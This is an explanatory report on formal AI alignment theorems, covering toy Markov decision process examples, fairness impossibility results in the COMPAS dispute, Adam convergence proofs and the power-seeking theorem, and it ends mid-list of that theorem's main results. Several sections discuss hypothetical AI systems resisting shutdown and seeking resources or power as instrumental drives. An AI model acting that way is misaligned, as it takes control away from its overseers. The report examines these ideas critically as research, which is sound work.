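# Formal alignment results and their unrealistic assumptions: what was proved, how it was over-read, and what survived

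## What a theorem about AI behaviour does and does not establish

Formal alignment results are theorems about how artificial agents would behave, or about what their builders can guarantee. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Its researchers turned to proofs partly because the systems that worried them did not yet exist, so they could not run experiments on them. The best-known results concern whether a risk score can be fair in several senses at once, whether optimal agents tend to gather power, whether a robot unsure of its goal will let people switch it off, how an idealised agent called AIXI behaves, what coherent preferences require, and whether any procedure could certify a superintelligent program as harmless.

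The formal alignment results in this report all have the form "if these assumptions hold, this conclusion follows". A correct proof establishes that conditional, but leaves open whether any actual machine satisfies the assumptions. Anyone who applies such a theorem to a chatbot or a warehouse robot is therefore also claiming that the assumptions hold for that system, or hold closely enough for the conclusion to carry over. That claim is empirical, and must be supported by measurement or by knowledge of how engineers built and trained the system. Over-reading a theorem means citing it for a claim that its stated assumptions do not cover.

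If a critic shows that one of a theorem's assumptions fails in some case, the theorem implies nothing about that case, and its conclusion may still be true there for another reason. A robot might resist shutdown even though no existing theorem applies to it.

### A robot with three end states

Much of this work starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, suppose a delivery robot is standing in a hall. If it goes left, it reaches a switch that turns it off permanently. If it goes right, it enters a corridor, where left leads to a charging dock and right leads to a workshop, and it stays in whichever it reaches. This gives five states, three of which the robot can never leave. For simplicity, every move succeeds.

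A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the robot collects that number at every time step it spends in that state. A discount rate, here 0.9, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step away and 0.81 two steps away. One unit of reward per step from the first step onward is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which comes to 9. The dock and the workshop are one step further away, so one unit per step there is worth 8.1.

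Suppose the owner wants deliveries and chooses reward function A, which gives 3 for the workshop, 1 for the dock and 0 for being off. At night the owner would rather save electricity and chooses reward function B, which gives 3 for being off, 1 for the dock and 0 for the workshop. Both functions give 0 for the hall and the corridor.

| Route | Value under A | Value under B |
|---|---|---|
| Left, to the off switch | 0 | 27 |
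| Right, then the dock | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Right, then the workshop | 24.3 | 0 |

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward. The optimal policy under reward function A is to go right and then to the workshop, while under B it is to go left and shut the robot down. The building, the robot and the available moves are the same in both cases, so any general claim about what "the optimal policy" does has to specify which reward functions it covers.

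Suppose the robot is unsure whether its owner wants A or B. It needs a prior, meaning the probabilities an agent assigns before it sees evidence, and here the prior gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. If we treat the totals in the table as utilities, or numbers for how good each outcome is, a route's expected utility is the average of its utilities weighted by the prior. Going left to the off switch scores 0.4 × 27 = 10.8, the dock scores 8.1, and the workshop scores 0.6 × 24.3 = 14.58, so an agent that maximises expected utility goes to the workshop. With even odds it would choose the off switch instead (13.5 against 12.15). If the prior gives B no probability but the owner wants B, the robot goes to the workshop and gets a utility of zero, even though its arithmetic is correct. A prior that excludes the truth, or gives it far too little weight, is misspecified.

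All of this concerns the best choice in the model, but engineers get a trained policy, which is whatever policy the learning process happens to produce. Suppose the robot learns by trial and error under A. It tries the switch on its first run and earns nothing, finds the dock on its second and earns 8.1, and from then on repeats what worked. Its trained policy is worth a third of the optimal one. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, provably finds an optimal policy in any finite MDP, given unlimited time to explore. But that guarantee is also conditional, and no training run is unlimited. A trained policy also need not aim at reward. If every workshop in training had a green door, the robot may have learned to go through green doors.

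### Four questions to ask of a result

Whether a theorem applies to a real system depends on which agents and environments it covers, what words such as "most" and "can" range over, and how much the conclusion changes when an assumption is slightly wrong.

For results about agents, the distinction between optimal and trained policies matters a great deal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power (roughly, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals). They wrote that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, and that in complex environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They also conjectured that the main conclusions would generalise, which may be right, but they did not prove it.

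A theorem can fail to apply because of a seemingly minor difference in the environment. In an ordinary MDP, the agent can see exactly which state it is in. Suppose the delivery robot's camera cannot distinguish the hall from the corridor. If the robot follows a fixed rule from camera image to action, it must take the same action in both places. It can go left and switch off, or go right twice and reach the workshop. It cannot reach the dock, even if the dock carries the highest reward, unless it remembers its last move or acts at random. Most real tasks are only partly observable, as Turner and colleagues acknowledged.

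A claim about "most" reward functions depends on which set is being counted. Suppose the rewards 0, 1 and 3 are assigned to the robot's three end states in each of the six possible orders. Going left, to the off switch, is optimal only in the two orders that give the switch the 3. In the other four the robot should go right, so avoiding the switch is optimal for most of these reward functions. This tells an owner very little about the robot in the hall, because owners do not choose reward functions at random, and one who wants the robot off at night will choose one of the two that favour the switch. The published theorem also counts over rearrangements of rewards among states, and according to a footnote in the paper, some of these may be more likely than others to be specified in practice. The word "can" is also easy to misread. "Agents of this kind can fail" often means that such an agent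 fails in some environment, perhaps one that the prover built for the purpose.

The remaining check is whether a small change in the assumptions changes the result. If the robot's rewards are changed to 2.8 for being off and 3 for the workshop, then at a discount rate of 0.93 turning off is worth 37.2 and going to the workshop about 37.1, so the robot turns itself off. At 0.94 the values are about 43.9 and 44.2, so it goes to work. Changing the discount rate by 0.01 reverses the robot's behaviour, even though the two options differ little in value at either rate. A slight error in the assumptions will therefore often invalidate a theorem about which action an agent takes but not one about how much value it obtains.

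### Why idealisation is no fault in itself

A false assumption does not in itself count against a theorem. Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) opens with the remark that "All theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true." Solow thought the skill lies in simplifying so that the results are not very sensitive to the simplification. He called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions do depend on it sensitively, and asked that crucial assumptions be reasonably realistic.

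The ideal gas law passes this test over a wide range. It is derived by treating a gas as point particles that exert no forces on one another at a distance, and no real gas is like that. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the volume of air at ordinary pressure still differs from the predicted volume by only about one part in ten thousand, and even at a hundred times that pressure the error is under one per cent. But at five hundred times ordinary pressure the true volume is about 32 per cent larger than predicted, and at 100 kelvin and ten times ordinary pressure, where air is a liquid, the law predicts about 22 times the true volume. Engineers can still use the law because they have measured where it starts to fail.

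In the middle of the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert showed that a body moving at constant speed through an idealised fluid, one that is incompressible and has no internal friction, meets no resistance. Real fluids do resist moving bodies. According to Grimberg, Pauls and Frisch (2008), in *Genesis of d'Alembert's paradox and analytical elaboration of the drag problem*, Adhémar Barré de Saint-Venant pointed out in 1846 that the vanishing resistance could come from leaving out viscosity, the fluid's internal friction. But the viscosity of air is very small, so one would expect including it to make only a very small correction. In 1904 the German physicist Ludwig Prandtl explained why the effect can be large. However small the viscosity, it acts strongly in a thin layer next to the body's surface, and for a blunt body this makes the flow break away and leave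 a low-pressure wake that pulls the body back. D'Alembert's mathematics was sound, and engineers still use frictionless theory for the flow outside that thin layer, where it works well.

It would have been hard to guess which result would hold up from the assumptions alone, which were point particles for the gas and no friction for drag. Finding out took measurements of the gas and, for drag, a better theory of what happens near the surface.

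Solow's own example shows a crucial assumption at work with numbers. The growth model he was criticising, which economists associate with Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, implied that a growing economy balances on a knife-edge. Suppose people save 10 per cent of income and each unit of yearly output needs 4 units of capital. Capital can then grow at 2.5 per cent a year. If the labour force grows at 3 per cent, unemployment rises without end, and if it grows at 2 per cent, machines stand idle in growing numbers. All of this depends on the assumption that production uses labour and capital in fixed proportions. Let firms substitute one for the other in the standard way, and the ratio of capital to output settles at the savings rate divided by the growth of the labour force, which is 3.3 in the one case and 5 in the other. Both economies grow steadily and the knife-edge is gone. (Historians have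 since objected that Harrod was asking a different question from Solow's, so the model's reputation may itself owe something to careless reading.)

### A false theorem and an over-read one

Over-reading a theorem is different from making an error in its proof, and the history of the training algorithm Adam includes both. Adam is the default method for adjusting a neural network's parameters during training. It divides each adjustment by a running measure of the size of recent gradients, the slopes that indicate which way to move each parameter. Its inventors, Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, published it with a proof that it converges on the best solution in a standard class of problems. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) showed that the proof was wrong because it assumed a certain quantity could never be negative, when for Adam it can be. They also gave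 a counterexample simple enough to work by hand.

Suppose an algorithm adjusts a single parameter x between −1 and 1 to minimise a loss. The loss is 3x on every third step and −x on the other two. Over three steps the losses add up to x, so the best fixed choice is −1. With one permitted setting of Adam, the large gradient moves x in the right direction by only about 1.05 times the step size, because Adam shrinks the gradient by dividing it by its own magnitude. The two small gradients then move x in the wrong direction by about 0.76 and 0.97 times the step size, so x drifts towards +1, the worst point. Here the theorem itself was false, and the remedy was to withdraw it or change the algorithm.

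Reddi and colleagues then proved a correct theorem about Adam, whose two main settings, β1 and β2, control how long past gradients influence its updates. They showed that for any fixed pair in which β1 is smaller than the square root of β2, there is a problem on which Adam fails to converge to the best solution. The usual defaults, 0.9 and 0.999, satisfy that condition, as do the values that developers reported for GPT-3 and the Llama models, so the result looked alarming for practice. Others designed a series of modified algorithms in response, but ordinary Adam continued to work in practice.

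In *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) observed that Reddi and colleagues chose the settings first and then built a problem on which Adam fails, while practitioners start with a problem and tune the settings to it. With the problem class held fixed, they proved that Adam converges, at least to the neighbourhood of a point where the overall slope is zero, once β2 exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem and β1 stays below the square root of β2. The two theorems are compatible. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) strengthened the negative theorem with a counterexample for every pair of settings from 0 up to but not including 1, using gradients that never exceed 3 in size. The positive result still holds, because these counterexamples are also built after the settings are chosen. Reddi and colleagues themselves wrote that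 avoiding the bad behaviour would require "problem-dependent" settings. Readers went wrong when they inferred, from the existence of a bad problem for any given settings, that the settings would be bad for their own problem.

Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, describes a similar problem in economics. A model becomes a "chameleon" when its assumptions have only a dubious connection to the world but people still apply its conclusions to the economy without enough scrutiny. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by Foss (2014) in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, says the process begins with a "bookshelf model" whose terms seem to have some relation to the real world and whose assumptions are not so unrealistic that readers would dismiss them immediately. Research on algorithmic fairness has a related complaint, the "formalism trap", about mathematical definitions that stand in for social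 concepts.

Most of the best-known theorems about AI behaviour resemble the second Adam result. Critics generally accept the proofs but dispute which machines, environments and goals they apply to.

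## Fairness impossibility theorems and how they were received

Anyone can check the assumptions of the theorems about fair risk scores against public data, which is not true of most formal results about AI. The theorems appeared during an argument about a score that American courts were already using.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Judges in many US courts see the score when they decide whether to release someone before trial. The argument began in May 2016 with ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a news investigation that found the tool biased against Black defendants. The analysis behind it, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the following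 two years. It counted any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend, which the table below calls a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrest, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to the error rates in the two middle rows. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged Black people nearly twice as often as white people, and among those with a new arrest, it failed to flag white people far more often than Black people. Northpointe pointed to the last row. A flagged defendant had roughly a 60 per cent chance of a new arrest whatever their race, so a judge could read a flag the same way for everyone. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021)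 quotes Northpointe's reply, which called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence" of using an unbiased rule to score groups with different risk distributions.

ProPublica answered that the tool looks very different to the people it wrongly flags. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* added a weaker argument from likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the share of reoffenders who receive it divided by the share of non-reoffenders who receive it. On the figures above, it is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.2 for white defendants, and ProPublica inferred that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black one. That does not follow, because a likelihood ratio does not account for how common reoffending was in each group. The last row of the table shows that flagged Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than flagged white defendants.

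### The two theorems

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that simple arithmetic links the two sides' measures. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that reoffends. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders the tool flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

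In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. Since these correct flags are a fraction PPV of all flags, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, the tool flags 350 of the 500 people who reoffend and about 233 of the 500 who do not, so its FPR is about 0.47. In the group with a base rate of 0.3, it flags 210 of the 300 who reoffend and 140 of the 700 who do not, so its FPR is 0.20. To lower the FPR in the first group to 0.20 at the same PPV, the tool would have to miss 70 per cent of that group's reoffenders. If it instead had an FPR of 0.20 and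 an FNR of 0.3 in both groups, its flags would be correct 78 per cent of the time in the first group and 60 per cent in the second.

So if base rates differ, a tool with equal PPV cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. The identity allows an exception when PPV is 1, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups, even if the tool misses many reoffenders. For example, a tool that flags one in five reoffenders in each group and nobody else satisfies all three equalities. This exception is slightly broader than perfect prediction, which authors usually give as the only exception besides equal base rates.

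Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores that are estimated probabilities. Their first condition is calibration within groups, which means that 40 per cent of the people in each group who score 0.4, for example, should reoffend. The second is that reoffenders receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for non-reoffenders. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data predict every person's outcome with certainty.

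The proof needs only two equations. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who reoffend. Let x be the average score of people who don't reoffend and y the average score of those who do. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. A group of 100 people with a base rate of 0.5 gives 50x + 50y = 50, and a group of 100 with a base rate of 0.3 gives 70x + 30y = 30. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at the scores, so the theorem covers a judge's private estimates as well as software.

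### How "not all equal" became "impossible"

Both theorems show that certain equalities cannot hold at the same time. They are known in the literature as "the impossibility of fairness", which is a much larger claim. Green quotes an article by Berk and colleagues concluding that "total fairness cannot be achieved", and a proponent of algorithmic justice who thought it "highly unlikely" that such an approach would advance, given the legal implications of the trade-offs. Green also overstates the result in his introduction, where he writes that an algorithm fair by one standard will inevitably be unfair by another, though he gives the exceptions later.

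Neither theorem implies that a fairer tool must be less accurate, and a perfectly accurate tool would meet all the criteria at once. Other readers still took the theorems to mean that developers must trade fairness away. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues write that researchers and practitioners responded by studying trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, and often built their audits around a single measure. They also cite work by Rodolfa and colleagues on four public policy problems, in which models with fair false negative rates lost almost no PPV.

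Some restatements change the theorem. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) says that the impossibility arises whenever groups differ systematically in the features that the classifier uses. Suppose everyone in one group has a 40 per cent risk, while half of the other group has a 20 per cent risk and half has 60. The groups have different features but the same base rate, so giving everyone a score of 0.4 meets all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. Such a score would be of little use to a court, but it disproves the restatement.

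The theorems imply that fairness is impossible only if fairness requires exact equality, the recorded outcomes are the right ones, a single score must meet every criterion, and a fixed decision follows from the score. People have challenged all four assumptions.

### Exact and approximate equality

Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated the worry about exactness and proved an approximate version of their theorem. If their conditions hold to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the scores come within f(ε) of perfect prediction, where f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4). Because f shrinks slowly as ε falls, the theorem restricts near-equality much less than exact equality. At an error of 5 per cent, f is about 0.32, while the two base rates in Broward County differ by only 0.12, so the theorem rules out nothing there. It would begin to rule anything out only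 at an error of about 1.2 per cent.

The identity also allows all three measures to be nearly equal across groups. If white defendants' figures stayed at a PPV of 0.59, an FNR of 0.48 and an FPR of 0.23, a tool with a PPV of 0.64 and an FNR of 0.52 for Black defendants would give them an FPR of 0.28. No measure would then differ by more than five points between the groups. However, this tool would miss 52 per cent of Black reoffenders, whereas COMPAS missed 28 per cent. Chouldechova had already plotted such combinations in her original paper, and described the feasible region as "quite large" even when PPV may differ only a little. This also counts against Northpointe's defence, because unequal base rates forced some gap in the error rates but not one as large as 21 points.

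Bell and colleagues divided each measure into steps of 0.01 and searched by computer for combinations of PPV, FPR and FNR that satisfy the identity for each pair of base rates. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, they found many solutions wherever the base rates differed by less than 20 points. The totals depend on the step size, so they are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

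They then used five real datasets, covering school exams in Ukraine, pupils in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes patients in Bangladesh and an American census survey. These gave 32 pairings of an outcome with an attribute such as sex or race. For each pairing, an optimiser searched for a set of people to select that would keep each group's FPR, FNR and PPV between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group, without lowering overall PPV. It succeeded in 29 pairings for at least some sizes of selection. Success depended on more than the gap in base rates. The optimiser succeeded for travel times by race, where base rates differed by up to 21 points, but failed for the Ukrainian language exam by sex, where they differed by 6 points but the outcome was rare.

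However, the optimiser had access to everyone's outcome when it chose, whereas a real tool has to predict outcomes. Bell and colleagues point out that a function that looks up each person's row would count as a model here, and they leave finding usable models to later work. Their experiment therefore shows that near-equal selections usually exist in real data, but not that anyone can train a tool to make them.

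It also matters whether the tolerance is set as a difference or a ratio. False positive rates of 0.002 and 0.04 differ by less than five percentage points, but the second is twenty times the first, which is why Bell and colleagues used ratios for the real data. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), which proves further impossibility results, also measures unfairness by ratios.

### Outcomes, scores and decisions

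COMPAS's critics and defenders both judged it against arrest records. Chouldechova warned that arrests are not the same as reoffending. In the FBI figures she cites, police had cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but police catch 80 per cent of the reoffenders in one group and 60 per cent in the other. The recorded base rates are then 40 and 30 per cent, so the theorem applies to the records even though the true rates are equal. Green accepts that some of the recorded difference between Black and white defendants is real, and attributes that part to past and present discrimination.

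Mistakes in assembling the data can also favour one side. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset included too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. This changed the predictive values that Northpointe had relied on but had little effect on the error rates that ProPublica had emphasised.

Equal base rates in the records do not guarantee fairness either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications, still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent.

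Different decisions call for different criteria, which makes it easier to give up the demand that one score meet them all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. For a score that a doctor interprets, it suggests calibration. Setting a separate cut-off for each group can equalise the error rates of an existing score, but Green notes that an explicitly higher cut-off for Black defendants would often violate American discrimination law.

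The effect of unequal error rates depends on what happens to people after they are flagged. Chouldechova analyzed a simple policy in which a flag adds a fixed amount to the penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average penalties then differ by that amount multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. ProPublica's figures imply an average of about 2.6 extra months for Black defendants if a flag adds twelve months, and about six extra days if it adds one month. If a flag brings help instead of punishment, a higher false positive rate may be an advantage.

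Green's answer focuses on these surrounding choices. He would lower the stakes of being judged high risk, and mentions jurisdictions that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without observing any rise in reoffending. He would also narrow the difference in base rates through education, welfare and housing. Eliminating the difference would meet one of the theorem's exceptions, so his "escape" is consistent with the mathematics, though it is little help to a judge deciding a case now. He also argues against treating the criteria as the goal. A perfectly accurate tool would satisfy them all, but at Broward County's base rates it would still flag 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white ones.

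### Whether the criteria measure fairness

The philosopher Brian Hedden went further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), arguing that most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. He imagined people who each hold a coin with a known bias and are sorted into two rooms. A predictor forecasts heads for anyone whose coin is more likely than not to land heads. It uses exactly the relevant information about each person and ignores the room, so it seems perfectly fair.

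Suppose rooms A and B each hold 100 people, and each person has a coin that lands heads either 80 or 20 per cent of the time. Half the people in room A have 80 per cent coins, but only 20 people in room B do. If we predict heads for the 80 per cent coins and tails for the rest, a forecast of heads is right 80 per cent of the time in both rooms. But on average the false positive rate is 20 per cent in room A and 6 per cent in room B, and the false negative rate is 20 per cent in room A and 50 per cent in room B. If these forecasts are unfair to nobody, then unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. Hedden concluded that, of the standard criteria, only calibration within groups might be necessary for fairness. On that view, the theorems do not reveal a conflict between kinds of fairness, because only one of the conflicting conditions could be a requirement of fairness.

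The example counters the claim that unequal error rates prove unfairness, but it applies less well to courts. A defendant's true chance of reoffending is unknown, so COMPAS must estimate it from other people's records. Coins also have no history of discrimination, and Green objects that risk scores treat the results of discrimination as neutral facts about individuals. Unequal error rates may still be a useful warning that something is wrong in the data or in the world.

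In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues named a more general mistake, the formalism trap. This is the failure of a mathematical definition to account for the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness, which can depend on procedure and context and remains open to political dispute. For example, two courts could have identical tables of scores and outcomes, but one lets defendants see and challenge their scores while the other keeps them secret. Every measure in the theorems would be the same for both courts, although many people would call only the first one fair. Chouldechova avoided the trap in her paper, which describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

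### What the theorems still rule out

None of these replies refutes the theorems, which still have practical uses. If base rates differ and a tool flags some people wrongly, its vendor cannot truthfully promise both equal PPV and equal error rates, and a better algorithm will not help unless it eliminates the false positives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calculated error rates for a calibrated score at base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, and the gap between the groups did not close at any threshold. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* concludes that studies should report several measures, because a single one can hide the trade-off. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly made no recommendation about how to resolve such conflicts.

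Later results extend the list of incompatible criteria. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) considers equal error rates together with statistical parity, which requires a tool to flag the same share of each group. In a group with base rate p, the share flagged is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR. If the error rates are equal but the base rates differ, the shares can match only when 1 − FNR equals FPR, so the tool flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate and does no better than random selection. This matters only where someone has reason to want both criteria, and Chouldechova thought statistical parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) covers every finite checklist of criteria and recovers the earlier theorems as the checklist grows. It also proves that when base rates differ, removing all group information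 from the data, both overall and within each outcome class, removes all of the data's predictive value.

Some of these lessons also apply to theorems about AI agents. "Power" in Turner and colleagues' theorem is a defined quantity, as "fairness" was here, but readers can easily take it in its everyday sense. An approximate version of a theorem may also be much weaker than it sounds. And a model may treat as fixed something that people could change, such as the penalty for being flagged.

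The comparison with theorems about optimal policies fails because their assumptions are harder to check. Chouldechova's identity is arithmetic about any table of predictions and outcomes, so it certainly applies to COMPAS, and anyone can read the recorded base rates from the data. People over-read the theorem by taking its conclusion to mean too much. It is often unclear whether theorems about optimal policies apply at all, because outside small models nobody can usually measure how far a trained policy is from optimal. Developers also cannot simply decide that a policy is close enough to optimal for a theorem to hold, the way a court can decide whether a five-point gap in error rates is acceptable.

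## The power-seeking theorem of 2021: what was proved

The theorem about optimal policies grew out of an informal argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His best-known example is a chess-playing robot. As he explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a robot that is off plays no more games, so a robot that values only chess will try to stop people from turning it off. It will also try to acquire space, time, matter and energy, because having more of these helps with almost any goal.

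Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive" because most people serve their goals by filing a tax return without having a drive to file one. He also allowed exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and an agent that cannot easily turn raw materials into anything useful may gain nothing by collecting them.

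Neither author offered a way to measure how wide the "wide range" of goals is, and sceptics replied that the worry came from projecting human motives onto machines. Turner and colleagues wanted to prove a version of the thesis that made no reference to human motives. They replaced "highly intelligent agents" with optimal policies in finite MDPs, replaced "tend to" with "optimal for most reward functions", and gave a formula for power. An earlier formal treatment had assumed that the agent's utility depends on resources. The new theory drops this assumption and puts no structure on the reward function, as Turner explains in his plain-language account, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019). In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner cited the result against people who propose simply switching off an AI that misbehaves.

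### Listing what the agent can do

The paper's running example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go directly to a terminal state, which can stand for shutdown, or it can go left or right. Left leads through a passage to two rooms, L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 indefinitely, but it must move from L2 to L1 on the next step. Right leads through another passage to rooms R1 and R2, and the agent can stay in either one or move between them. The two sides are identical except that the agent can stay in R2 but not in L2.

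Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its visit distribution, the discounted time the agent spends in each state. This lets them compare the two sides without choosing a reward function. If γ is the discount rate, being in a state at time t adds γ^t to that state's entry (multiplied by the probability of being there, if moves are random). At γ = 0.5, an agent that starts in L1 and stays there has an entry of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2, for L1. An agent that starts in L1 and alternates with L2 has 4/3 for L1 and 2/3 for L2. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ). The policy's value is the sum of each entry times that state's reward.

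An agent in L1 therefore has two visit distributions to choose from, while an agent in the shutdown state has one. An agent in R1 has three, because it can stay, alternate between R1 and R2, or move to R2 and stay. Alternating is never the only best choice, because the agent could do at least as well by staying in whichever room has the higher reward. The paper calls such options dominated, and its proofs can ignore them.

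### The definition of POWER

An agent has a lot of power in a state if it could do well from there under many different reward functions. Let V\*(s, γ) be the value of the best policy from state s under reward function R. The paper writes its own measure in capitals and defines it as

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that first reward. The factor in front converts a discounted total into a reward per step, so the result does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

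Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state the agent receives the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. In R1 it can settle in the better of two rooms, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. For L1, let a be its reward and b be L2's. Staying in L1 gives a per step, while alternating between L1 and L2 gives (b + γa)/(1 + γ), which is higher whenever b is greater than a. The best the agent can do is therefore [max(a, b) + γa]/(1 + γ). Since the maximum averages 2/3 and a averages 1/2, the POWER of L1 is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

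| State | POWER | At γ = 0.5 | As γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L1 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| R1 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

L1 falls between the other two because the agent can receive a high reward in L2 only on every other step. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Because this definition compares actions, a policy can seek POWER at one step and give it up at the next, like someone who earns money and then spends it.

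These figures depend on the uniform distribution. If only shutdown carries a reward, shutdown has the highest POWER and R1 has none. Saying that R1 "really" offers more power therefore requires a claim that does not depend on a particular choice of rewards.

### Permutations, orbits and "most"

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" bases its result on permuting rewards among states. A permutation of a reward function assigns the same rewards to different states, and the orbit of a reward function is the set of all its permutations. Eight states with eight different rewards give an orbit of 40,320 reward functions. A probability distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which is the set of distributions produced by permuting the states. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, as in the uniform example, permuting the states leaves the distribution unchanged,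 so its orbit has only one member.

The paper compares two quantities, f₁ and f₂, that depend on the rewards, such as the POWER of R1 and the POWER of L1. The notation f₁ ≥most f₂ means that in every orbit, ignoring ties, at least as many members have f₁ > f₂ as have f₁ < f₂.

This sense of "most" is weaker than the everyday one because it allows a draw. Suppose γ is 0.5. If one state of the example has a reward of 1 and the other seven have 0, the orbit has eight members. Going right is best in the three where the reward is in the right-hand passage, in R1 or in R2, and going left is best in the three where it is in the left-hand passage, in L1 or in L2. In the other two, shutdown is best or the agent's choice makes no difference. If two states have a reward of 1, the orbit has 28 members. Going right is best in 9 of them, going left is best in 6, the two tie for best in 6, and shutdown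 is best in 7.

Swapping the rewards of the two passages, of L1 and R1, and of L2 and R2 shows that left never wins such a count. Anything the agent can do on the left, it can also do on the right, so if going left is better under some reward function, going right is better after the swap. Different reward functions remain different when swapped, so each member of the orbit that favours left has its own partner that favours right, and the members favouring right are at least as numerous. Some members that favour right have no partner that favours left. For example, the swap changes nothing if L2 and R2 both carry a reward of 1, but going right is then worth 0.5, because the agent can stay in R2, while going left is worth only 1/3.

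### The three main results

Proposition 6.9 generalises this argument. Let F(s, a) be the set of visit distributions available from state s if the agent takes action a there. F(s, a) contains a copy of F(s, a′) if some exchange of states, which swaps them in pairs or leaves them in place, turns every member of F(s, a′) into a member of F(s, a). When it does, two conclusions follow for every discount rate from 0 to 1:

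- average POWER after a ≥most average POWER after a′, provided that the agent cannot return to s after a′;
- P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal), provided that the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions (or an equivalent one) at s.

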